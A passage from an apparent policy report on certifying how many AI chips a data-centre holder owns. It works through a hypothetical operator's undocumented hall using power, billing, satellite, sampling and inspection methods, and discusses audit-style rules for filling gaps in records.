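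The price estimate can be just as inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chips smuggled to China, lists one alleged diversion of about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million at the manufacturer's price, or $25,000 each. The buyer that used a Malaysian shell company paid about $50,000 each. The certifier should therefore take the price from an invoice for the same model, in the same quarter and from the same kind of seller. Some error will still remain, since smaller cloud companies pay 5 to 10 per cent more than hyperscalers for similar servers.

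Total capital spending can reveal a bad estimate, though it is too broad to divide in this way. Epoch AI first assumed that Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue stayed at 11 per cent in 2025. This implied that Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's investment during a boom in AI spending, which seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13 per cent. The same check is of little use for Amazon, which also spends heavily on warehouses.

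For the third hall, the failed company's bank payments could supply the spending figure, provided that they name a server builder.

### Dividing metered power by power per chip

The third hall does have an electricity meter, and its servers draw 9.0 megawatts (MW) on average. The calculation is:

chips running = average server load ÷ (full-load power per chip × load factor)

The load factor is the servers' average power draw as a share of their full-load power. NVIDIA specifies a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for its eight-chip H100 server, or 1.275 kW per chip, which includes each chip's share of the processors, memory and fans. If every server ran at that maximum, 9,000 kW would supply about 7,060 chips. The estimate for the hall rises to about 7,430 chips at a load factor of 95 per cent, 8,300 at 85 per cent and 9,410 at 75 per cent, so the choice among these load factors can change it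 by nearly 2,000 chips.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server trained an image classifier and a language model, then ran a stress test that kept its AI chips and CPUs busy at the same time. The table applies these measurements to the invented hall, alongside the three assumed load factors.

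| Load factor | Where it comes from | Power per chip | Chips implied by 9.0 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Assumption | 1.21 kW | 7,430 |
| 85% | Assumption | 1.08 kW | 8,300 |
| 83% | Highest reading in the stress test | 1.06 kW | 8,490 |
| 78% | Training a language model | 0.99 kW | 9,090 |
| 75% | Assumption | 0.96 kW | 9,410 |
| 61% | Training an image classifier, large batches | 0.78 kW | 11,500 |
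| 46% | Training an image classifier, small batches | 0.59 kW | 15,380 |
| 18% | Idle | 0.23 kW | 38,710 |

The Brookhaven server never reached 85 per cent. If the third hall's servers behave like it, 7,430 is too low and the true figure is probably nearer 9,000. But Latif and colleagues tested only one server with one cooling system, and they warn that fans, memory and processors vary between suppliers. The range of 7,430 to 9,410 is still a fair starting point for the hall, though the lower end needs support from the operator's data.

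The first two halls may provide that support. Their 30,000 listed chips would draw 38.25 MW at full power, so the certifier can divide the halls' metered load by 38.25 MW to get a load factor for this operator's machines. That load factor will apply to the third hall only if customers there run similar work. Using measurements could greatly reduce the error. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports errors of 27 to 37 per cent for power estimates based on the manufacturer's rating, against an average of 11.5 per cent for a model fitted to measurements. Even an 11.5 per cent error on 8,300 chips is about 950 chips, more than the 757 H100s that fit under the US licence threshold.

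Idle servers distort the estimate most. If four-fifths of the servers are training language models and the rest are on but idle, the average falls to 0.84 kW per chip, and 9.0 MW implies about 10,730 chips. Hourly readings help because few servers are likely to be idle in the busiest hours of the year. Chips that are switched off or in storage draw no power, so a power reading alone can't establish the maximum number of chips.

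The certifier also has to find out what the meter measures. If it covers network switches and storage as well as servers, dividing by 1.14, Epoch AI's usual allowance, cuts the middle estimate from 8,300 chips to about 7,290. If the meter is at the building's grid connection, the 9.0 MW also includes cooling, and dividing by a further 1.4, a typical factor, cuts the estimate to about 5,200. All these figures assume H100s. Going by Epoch AI's power figures, 9.0 MW of servers at full power could instead be about 4,900 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

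**Chip-hours.** A cloud company's billing records offer a separate route. One chip rented for one hour is a chip-hour, and:

chips = chip-hours billed ÷ (hours in the period × share of hours billed)

A hall that bills 4.8 million chip-hours in a 30-day month has at least 6,667 chips, because no chip can work more than 720 hours in that month. If customers rent the average chip 80 per cent of the time, the hall has about 8,330. The minimum holds as long as the bills are genuine and the hours all came from that hall, but the higher estimate also depends on the 80 per cent figure being right.

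Epoch AI checked its estimate for CoreWeave, a large American company that rents out AI chips, by running this calculation in reverse, from chips to revenue. It assumed rents of $2 an hour for H100s and $3 for newer chips, with 80 per cent of hours sold, and got revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The match supports the estimate, but not strongly, because assuming 70 per cent of hours sold would have given only $4.3 billion.

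### Reading capacity from satellite images and permits

Sometimes the holder won't hand over meter readings, or the certifier is working for a foreign government and can't ask. The cooling equipment outside a data centre then gives a rough idea of the power inside, because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of large AI data centres sets out the steps:

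IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity that goes to computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, the server overhead accounts for processors and fans inside the servers, and the IT overhead accounts for network switches and similar equipment. An analyst finds the capacity of each cooling unit by identifying its type, counting its fans and measuring them on a high-resolution image. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to the specifications of hundreds of products.

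At a Google site in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 MW of cooling for seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly what a permit stated. But a unit's capacity can be double or half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 8,300 chips, that would mean a range of roughly 5,900 to 11,600, with a one-in-five chance that the true number lies outside it.

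Misidentifying cooling equipment causes larger errors than miscounting fans. Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for the building. Some standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

Permits fill some of these gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit that lists the number of generators and the power of each. Operators often install enough generators to power the whole site, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

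This method estimates the number of chips from the cooling capacity visible in a satellite image, so it overstates the count in a half-empty building but is useful for setting an upper limit. An auditor with access to the hypothetical operator's site would learn little from a satellite image, but could do the same calculation from the third hall's electrical drawings to find the most chips it could run.

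### Combining estimates that share a source

Two independent estimates are better than one because their errors partly cancel. If each has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 1,000 chips, their average has a standard error of about 710. If one estimate is more precise, the certifier should give it more weight, in proportion to one over the square of its standard error.

The gain shrinks when both estimates rest on the same input. For two equally good estimates with standard error *s* and correlation *r*, the error of the average is:

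*s* × √((1 + *r*) ÷ 2)

A second estimate reduces the error only from 1,000 to about 950 if the correlation is 0.8, and not at all if the correlation is 1. The metered-power and cooling methods both divide by the power per chip, so if the third hall contains something other than H100s, both will be wrong in the same direction and their agreement will be misleading. A creditor's schedule of leased chips is a better second source because it shares no inputs with either method.

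Estimates of smuggling show how hard this is to avoid. Epoch AI made two, one from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and one from reports of sellers in China:

- Diversion: 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
- Resale: 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two models' estimates into 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The new lower limit is well above that of either model because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two as if their errors were independent. Several smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true range for the combined figure is probably wider than the published one. Epoch AI did correct for the same problem within the resale model, where it gave the three parts of 2025 a shared source of error because treating them as independent would have made the year's total look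 more certain than it was.

Other researchers' estimates provide less confirmation than they seem to. Grunewald and Fist's report on smuggling, published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, started from that figure and added its own estimate for 2025 to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for its resale estimate. The three estimates overlap comfortably, which is to be expected because the other two draw on CNAS's work.

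Customs data are a better check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, and it does not depend on indictments or interviews with sellers. However, converting it to a number of chips again requires assuming a price, which is uncertain.

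When two sound estimates differ widely, averaging them is usually a mistake. The certifier should first check whether one counts chips bought and the other counts chips running.

### The fullest public estimate, and its corrections

Epoch AI's ownership database is the most complete attempt to estimate AI compute holdings worldwide, as a certifier would for a single holder. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) announced it on 6 April 2026. Google owned the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. By Epoch AI's later count, the five largest hyperscalers held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

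Epoch AI estimated the hyperscalers' holdings by dividing Nvidia's sales among them, xAI's from data centre capacity, and CoreWeave's from power. CoreWeave had told investors that it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW during 2024, which is 1,472 watts per chip. Nvidia's specification multiplied by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.14 gives 1,454 watts, a difference of about 1 per cent. Both figures describe installed capacity, so the comparison needs no load factor. Epoch AI then applied similar per-chip figures for newer chips to the megawatts that CoreWeave reported each quarter of 2025.

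Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to get ranges. The simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible spread, and the analysts report the median with the 5th and 95th percentiles. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns against comparing owners by whether their ranges overlap. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the figures for all large customers rise together, so the order of two companies can be fairly certain even when their ranges overlap.

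The range from a simulation reflects only the uncertainties included in it. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had working chips equivalent to 781,000 H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3 per cent either way. Its cross-check, which used the ratio of computing power to electricity at Abilene, gave 734,000. That figure is outside the range, which suggests that the range is too narrow, although Epoch AI describes the two estimates as aligned and a 6 per cent difference is fine for most purposes.

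None of the ranges had allowed for the largest known mistake, a double count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data recorded it on 15 April 2026, nine days after the launch. Epoch AI had assigned Nvidia chips to Oracle without properly subtracting them from "Other", which inflated "Other" and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent. The correction brought the owners' figures back into line with Epoch AI's separate total for chip sales. Certifiers can check in the same way whether the parts of any inventory add up to a separately calculated total. Leftover categories deserve the closest look, since chips reassigned to a named owner can easily remain in them.

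Two weeks later, Epoch AI added its estimate of smuggled chips as a separate owner, which is hidden by default. These chips could also be counted twice. Nvidia first sold them to other buyers, which Epoch AI assumes were mostly server builders and smaller cloud companies in Asia, so the world total already included them. Anyone who adds them to China's holdings has to subtract them from another owner's.

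ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of the total comes from about 1.5 million H20s, a slow chip that Nvidia designed for China and that counts as only 0.15 of an H100. Nvidia's China-only models are relatively easy to trace. ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty to the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the United States restricted it in 2022, so estimators have to guess how many went to China.

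Uncertainty about the A100s can't explain the whole range. They contribute about 62,000 H100-equivalents, and removing all of them would leave 400,000, which is still above the bottom of the range. To reach the top through A100s alone, Chinese companies would have had to buy about 540,000 of them, while the central estimate is 198,000. ChinaTalk says its error bars also allow for a pending Alibaba order of AMD chips, which would account for some of the upper end. The rest must come from uncertainty about the other chip models.

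ChinaTalk took its figures for legal sales from Epoch AI's data, so again the two estimates are not independent. Even so, a range of roughly 20 per cent either way is narrow for this subject. For smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's estimate ranges from 193,500 to 1,345,000, and news of a single alleged plot raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### Filling the gap with a best estimate

After finding a range, the certifier has to decide which number to enter. One policy is to use the most likely figure and test it for bias. Financial auditors do this under International Standard on Auditing 540, which covers estimates in company accounts, such as a bank's expected loan losses. Its procedures carry over well to estimates of chip holdings.

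The standard allows auditors to examine an estimate by looking at what happened afterwards, by testing the method, data and assumptions that management used, or by developing their own figure or range for comparison. Later evidence could include a sample count of the third hall or a supplier's late reply. An auditor's range may include only amounts that the evidence supports, which counts against 7,430 for the third hall unless the operator can show that its servers run at 95 per cent load.

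Auditors also have to look for management bias, even when each assumption seems reasonable. The invented operator might propose a load factor of 75 per cent to its bank, which yields 9,410 chips, and 95 per cent to a regulator enforcing a cap, which yields 7,430. Either may pass as a professional judgement when seen alone. The certifier should ask which load factor the operator uses for its own electricity budget, and whether it has changed its method since the last certificate. If the operator's earlier estimates all turned out too high, the current one probably is too.

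A best estimate is the right choice for statistics, because errors in different holders' figures tend to cancel in the total. But it means that holders lose nothing by keeping poor records. Half the time the estimate will err in the holder's favour, and holders who know the truth can dispute only the estimates that err against them.

### Filling the gap with an unfavourable figure

The other policy is to enter a figure that is deliberately unfavourable to the holder. American power plants have worked this way for decades. Many must measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously, and when a monitor fails, they must report a substitute value for each missing hour. *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), makes the substitute less favourable to the plant as the monitor's percentage of operating hours with valid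 data falls. Plants calculate that percentage under eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*.

| Valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile of recent readings |
| 90 to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile |
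| 80 to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

"Recent" means the last 720 operating hours with valid data. A short failure barely affects a plant with a good record, but a plant that neglects its monitor has to report the worst case. This gives the operator a reason to repair the monitor quickly, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hide anything. Plants with pollution controls may use a lower substitute value if they can show that the controls were working.

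The EU's Monitoring and Reporting Regulation of 2018, which applies to companies in its emissions trading system, is simpler than the American rule. An operator with missing data has to use a conservative substitute, one that doesn't understate emissions, and write down the method for the authorities to approve. For missing hours of measured gas concentration, the substitute is the average plus twice the standard deviation. The penalty for missing data therefore depends on how much the readings vary, whereas under the American rule it depends on how many are missing.

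If a certifier borrowed the American tiers for chips, the invented operator would be on the edge of the worst tier. Its 30,000 listed chips are 80.2 per cent of the total if the third hall holds 7,430 chips and 76.1 per cent if it holds 9,410. Because this percentage depends on the missing count, a scheme for chips would need another measure, such as the share of server power in halls with complete records. In the worst tier, the certifier would replace the missing count with the largest number of chips that the third hall's power supply and cooling could support.

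The cautious figure for a missing entry is high when the rule caps holdings and low when it sets a minimum, such as a loan agreement that requires the borrower to keep a certain number of chips. The power-plant rules already contain a similar reversal. eCFR's *Missing data procedures for moisture* generally requires plants to replace missing readings of exhaust moisture with low values, changing "the greater of" to "the lesser of" and the 90th percentile to the 10th. For certain nitrogen oxide formulas, it switches back to high values. A plant that uses both kinds of formula can't satisfy both with one substitute value, so it has to ask the regulator to approve a different procedure.

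A certificate that serves both a lender and a treaty partner raises the same difficulty, and the simplest solution is to calculate two figures. To meet a lender's minimum, the invented operator could count 37,430 chips, or only 30,000 if the lender doesn't accept estimated entries. To comply with a treaty cap, it would have to count at least 39,410, and more if the certifier can't rule out idle servers. The best estimate is about 38,300.

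Unfavourable figures have drawbacks. A regulator who added up the high figures of a hundred holders would greatly overstate the national total, so the best estimate should always stay on file beside the unfavourable one. Unfavourable figures can also penalise a holder that did nothing wrong, such as an operator that inherited the gap in its records from a bankrupt company. And they deter concealment only if they are worse for the holder than the truth. A holder with 15,000 chips in an undocumented hall would gladly accept being assigned 9,410, so when checking compliance with a cap, the certifier should base the figure on how many chips the hall could hold. An honest operator that finds this too harsh can hand over its hourly meter readings and let the certifier in to count the chips.

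## Counting chips on site and confirming them remotely

A certifier who can get into the building can count the chips instead of inferring their number from an electricity meter. But the count has to allow for the holder knowing the building far better than the certifier does, and for the possibility that a chip in a rack in September arrived after the June cut-off.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to see a site it suspects. No such agreement exists yet, so the procedures described here come mainly from export control and financial audit.

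### The order of an inspection

Avellar and Grunewald set out an inspection that BIS or an accredited auditor could carry out on exported chips. The holder first sends its inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and any export licence and end-use statement. It also sends the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The certifier should keep a dated copy of the inventory so that any later edits are obvious.

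The certifier then uses its own random numbers to choose which chips to inspect, and tells the holder which ones only on arrival. If the holder chose the chips, the result would apply only to those it was willing to show.

Next, the certifier reads the serial numbers. In an H100 server, the chips' labels are usually inside the case, so reading them means shutting down the machine and opening it. The server's software can list all eight serial numbers in seconds, but the holder controls that software. A sensible compromise is to take software readings for the whole sample, then open a few of those servers at random and compare the labels with the readings.

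Even a perfect set of labels doesn't prove that working chips are present. In 2026, US prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server builder Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* values the servers at around $2.5 billion. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges that non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. If the allegations are true, an inspector who only compared stickers with a list would have found nothing wrong.

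Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check people's credentials against the names submitted earlier, look for signs of tampering on the labels, and test that the equipment works. A certifier can also run a short computing job on each selected server while watching its power draw. The server that Latif and colleagues tested at Brookhaven drew under 2 kW when idle and about 8.5 kW at its busiest, so a real load should be easy to see. Some servers will be running customers' jobs, and the certifier may have to wait for those to finish.

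Attestation gives stronger evidence of a chip's identity than a sticker. The certifier sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the certifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is different each time, an old answer can't be reused. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then using attestation to confirm powered-on chips, since attestation takes more time and resources. A valid signature shows that a particular chip exists and is switched on, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in. During a visit, the certifier should therefore request the signature from the machine it is inspecting and compare the result with that machine's label.

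Finally, the certifier collects the evidence and writes a report. Avellar and Grunewald ask for timestamped, geotagged photographs of the equipment and screenshots of the matching inventory records. Their report lists the chips by serial number, any discrepancies, the explanations or proposed corrections, and recommended follow-up. A report that supports a certificate of holdings should also describe how the certifier drew the sample and which rooms it didn't enter, because a later reader can't reconstruct either.

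### What auditors do when they count stock

Financial auditors have a standard for physical counts of inventory, International Standard on Auditing 501. Inventory means goods that a company holds for sale or for use in production. This includes a chip dealer's stock, but a data centre operator's installed chips are normally fixed assets, so a certifier who used the standard's method to count them would be applying it outside its scope.

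If inventory is material to the accounts, the auditor must attend the company's count unless this is impracticable. The auditor evaluates management's instructions to the counters, observes whether the counters follow them, inspects the goods and makes test counts. These normally include checking entries on the count sheets against the shelves and items on the shelves against the sheets. Afterwards, the auditor checks that the final inventory records match the count.

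An auditor can't skip the count just because attending would be costly or inconvenient. If attending is impracticable, for instance because the location is dangerous, the auditor has to find other evidence, such as records showing that goods the company bought before the count were later sold. If there isn't enough evidence, the auditor has to modify the opinion. For goods in someone else's warehouse, the auditor asks the warehouse to confirm the quantity and condition, inspects the goods, or does both. The same approach would suit chips that a holder keeps in a landlord's data centre.

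If staff move servers between two halls during the count, the certifier may count some twice and miss others. The simplest precaution is to stop all movements until the count is over, or to count both halls at once.

**Counts after the cut-off date.** Auditors often count on a different day from the date of the accounts, and the standard then requires them to test whether the company properly recorded the changes in between. For chips counted after the cut-off:

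chips at cut-off = chips counted − arrivals since cut-off + departures since cut-off

If a hall has 1,000 chips on 31 August, and has received 80 and sent away 24 since the 30 June cut-off, it held 944 at the cut-off. A count closer to the cut-off leaves fewer movements to reconstruct. Arrivals and departures need evidence from outside the holder's log, such as carriers' records and repair tickets, or the certified figure will be only as reliable as that log. Hourly electricity readings are a useful check because gaining or losing hundreds of working chips would normally cause a step in the hall's power draw.

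### A sample of the 30,000 listed chips

The invented operator's first two halls have a list, so the certifier can test existence without looking at every chip. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random draw of *n* chips includes none of the missing ones is approximately:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

Suppose the certifier draws 297 of the 30,000 chips on the list and finds all 297. If 300 chips, or 1 per cent of the list, were missing, the formula would give a 5.05 per cent chance of this result. The exact chance is slightly lower, at 4.98 per cent, because the certifier never draws the same chip twice. The certifier can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 300 chips are missing.

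The sample size depends mostly on how large an error the certifier wants to rule out, and hardly at all on the length of the list. For the hypothetical operator's list, each row of the table gives the smallest sample that, if it contains no errors, rules out a given loss at 95 per cent confidence. For a list of a million chips, ruling out a 1 per cent loss at the same confidence would take 299 draws.

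| Missing chips to rule out | Share of the list | Chips to draw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 5% | 59 |
| 300 | 1% | 297 |
| 150 | 0.5% | 592 |
| 17 | 0.06% | 4,846 |

A hidden cluster of the size in the last row would violate the MIRI draft treaty. To detect a cluster of that size, the certifier might as well read every serial number.

After a clean sample of 297, up to 299 of the 30,000 chips could still be missing at the chosen level of confidence. The certifier therefore has to state a floor of 29,701 rather than 30,000, even though a bank is unlikely to mind the difference.

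If one of the 297 is missing, the certifier shouldn't replace it with another draw. One failure raises the upper limit from about 300 missing chips to about 475. The certifier should check the repair records before counting a failure, though, because honest operators will have some mismatches. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45 per cent of the chips each year. At that rate, the hypothetical operator would replace about 135 of its 30,000 chips annually. If nobody had updated the list for a year, a random sample of 297 would have about a three-in-four chance of including at least one chip that had since gone back to the maker.

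The certifier also has to draw individual chips at random, not whole servers. Reading all eight chips in 38 random servers is much quicker and produces 304 serial numbers, but if chips disappear a whole server at a time, the sample is effectively only 38 items. Even if every chip in it were present, up to about 280 servers, or more than 2,200 chips, could still be missing. A random draw of 297 separate chips is worth the extra work of opening or querying about 285 servers.

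A clean sample still doesn't test completeness, because every chip in it came from the holder's list.

### Counting the third hall

The third hall has no list, so the certifier has to sample places instead of chips. The certifier should number the hall's 260 racks while walking through it, because the holder's rack map may be out of date. The certifier should count the storerooms separately.

Suppose the certifier picks 40 racks at random and counts every chip in them. The average is 31.2 chips per rack, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 2.0. A rack with four eight-chip servers holds 32, so most racks are probably full and a few have gaps. The estimate for the whole hall is:

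260 × 31.2 = 8,112 chips

The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is:

2.02 × 260 × (2.0 ÷ √40) × √(1 − 40 ÷ 260) ≈ 153 chips

The 2.02 is the usual multiplier for 95 per cent confidence with a sample of this size. The last term reduces the margin because the certifier already knows what is in 40 of the racks. At that confidence level, the hall holds between 7,959 and 8,265 chips, as long as the unopened racks resemble the opened ones. If the certifier counted 80 racks and found the same spread, the margin would fall to about 96 chips.

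The power data gave a range of 7,430 to 9,410, which is more than six times as wide. The count falls inside it, but the metered power is high for that many chips. The 8,112 H100s would fill 1,014 eight-chip servers, and if those servers drew the full 9.0 MW, they would be running at 87 per cent of their rated power, higher than the Brookhaven server reached even in its stress test. One likely explanation is that the meter also covers network switches and storage. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for those, the figure falls to 76 per cent, close to the 78 per cent that the Brookhaven server drew while training a language model. The meter might also supply chips in a room the certifier hasn't seen. An electrician can settle the question by tracing the circuits.

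### Rebuilding the lost records from serial numbers

After counting the chips in 40 racks, the certifier should consider reading the serial numbers in the other 220. This would remove the sampling error and begin to replace the failed company's purchase files.

The certifier can look up the serial numbers in Nvidia's sales records and the server builder's build records to find out who ordered each machine. If the order went through a distributor, the certifier can ask the distributor about that specific server, a question that is easier to answer than a general request about a defunct company. Creditors' schedules and leasing contracts often list serial numbers too, so the same serial numbers can show which chips the operator doesn't own.

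Reading serial numbers also helps trace chips that are no longer in the hall. Once the certifier has used the serial numbers on a few servers to identify the builder and the order numbers, it can ask the builder for a list of everything on those orders. The operator can then look for a record of the sale, return or destruction of any listed chip that isn't in the hall. This works only if at least one server from the order is still there, so it would miss any order that the failed company sold in full.

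The certificate would list the third hall's chips as verified rather than estimated once the certifier had read them from working machines. The estimate would still matter for any chips the failed company bought and moved elsewhere.

### Checks without a visit

Visits are expensive, and a certifier may want to confirm between visits that the chips are still there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose locating the chips once and then tracking them with security cameras or on-chip mechanisms. They note that physical inspections could start immediately if governments gave inspectors access, while on-chip mechanisms probably need better protection against tampering.

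Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods for checking the location of exported chips. The table adds what they write about cost.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion | Cost | Already in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, with a lot of staff time | Yes |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Lower than a visit | In similar forms |
| Live video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than a visit | In similar forms |
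| Short-notice return of chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | No travel for inspectors, but secure storage and trained staff at embassies | No |
| Signal delay | High | Not invasive | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | No |

"High" means state-linked buyers, companies that use intermediaries, and brokers that specialise in forbidden sales would find a method difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated actor could get around it. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not test results. They also concern whether known chips have left an authorised place, which is an easier question than how many chips a holder has.

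Nuclear inspectors have long used fixed cameras, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps in containers that reveal tampering. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to prove its identity cryptographically and to be in view of another camera. In a remote walkthrough, the holder's staff carry the camera while the auditor directs them and makes unexpected requests, such as asking them to open a particular rack or hold up a code. The main weakness of both methods is that the certifier sees only images, which a dishonest holder might stage or fake. A walkthrough seems good enough for an honest operator updating last year's certificate, but not for a first certificate or a holder under suspicion.

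In a return request, which needs no pictures, BIS would select chips at random by serial number and give the holder perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Because the deadline is short, a chip that arrives on time was probably already in the country. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already swap out failed chips. They also propose keeping a reserve stock of chips to replace the ones sent in.

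The number of returns needed is a bigger problem for certificates. If a tenth of a holder's chips are gone, 29 random requests have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. To give the same assurance about a 1 per cent shortfall as the sample of 297, the hypothetical operator would have to remove and ship 297 chips within two days. Return requests can therefore deter large diversions, but they are a poor way to count chips. They also require a register of chips and owners, which BIS doesn't have.

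Signal delay can show the maximum distance between a chip and a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the server sends the chip a message and receives a signed answer after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. Answers to several servers narrow the area further. A slow answer proves little, since networks are often slow for innocent reasons.

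This is precise enough to show that a chip is in the right country, at least if the country is large or the servers are close to its borders. It can't distinguish between two halls in the same town. According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. The method works only on chips that are installed, switched on and connected to a network, so it misses those in transit or storage.

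The "High" rating for signal delay looks generous. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that someone with enough control over the network, or over the servers that do the timing, could distort the result, which is close to their own definition of "Medium". Scher and Thiergart add that the method depends on protecting the chip's secret key. Signal delay's main advantages are that it is cheap and works all year round, which makes it a good way to decide where to send inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using it this way, with video as a regular supplement and visits for high-risk exports and anomalies.

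A system that checks only declared sites can miss undeclared ones. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the IAEA's early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency later began to consider all the information it had about a state. Certifying chip holdings similarly requires comparing the count with evidence from suppliers, however good the inspections are.

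### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data centre chips, is the closest thing to a working remote inventory. The customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) lists the data that the first version collected: an inventory of the chips, physical location, how busy the chips were, power draw, temperature, and the performance of memory and connections. The program can't switch chips off or change how they behave.

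Jacobs expected it to do little against smuggling because operators could decline to join. Nvidia has since made declining harder for some of them. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, but did not automatically receive location data from every customer. On 30 November 2026 (date confirmed by Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*), Nvidia announced a much wider requirement. Neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use the service so that Nvidia can verify the chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections.

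Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Koopmanschap and Barten use a figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, which would put the coverage at around 0.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because their figure comes from Epoch AI and seems to be in H100-equivalents. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips physically after delivery, but TechRadar notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for customers that don't comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave neither a starting date nor the exact method for checking locations during an audit.

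The dates may be the most valuable feature for a certifier. A count made in September has to be adjusted back to June, whereas a service that was running on 30 June could have a record from that day. Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, so the invented operator could have had a record for its cut-off date if it had enrolled immediately.

The record would have large gaps. The program runs only on working servers where someone has installed it, so it misses chips that are in storage, switched off, or in servers without the program. It also leaves out chips from other makers. It can therefore support a minimum count of the chips held, but it can't establish a maximum.

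TecnoAndroid reports that the service works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but offers attestation only for the two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, the hypothetical operator's H100 readings would come from servers the operator controls, without cryptographic proof from the chips. Those readings would be closer to recorded entries than to verified ones until the certifier had independently confirmed some of them.

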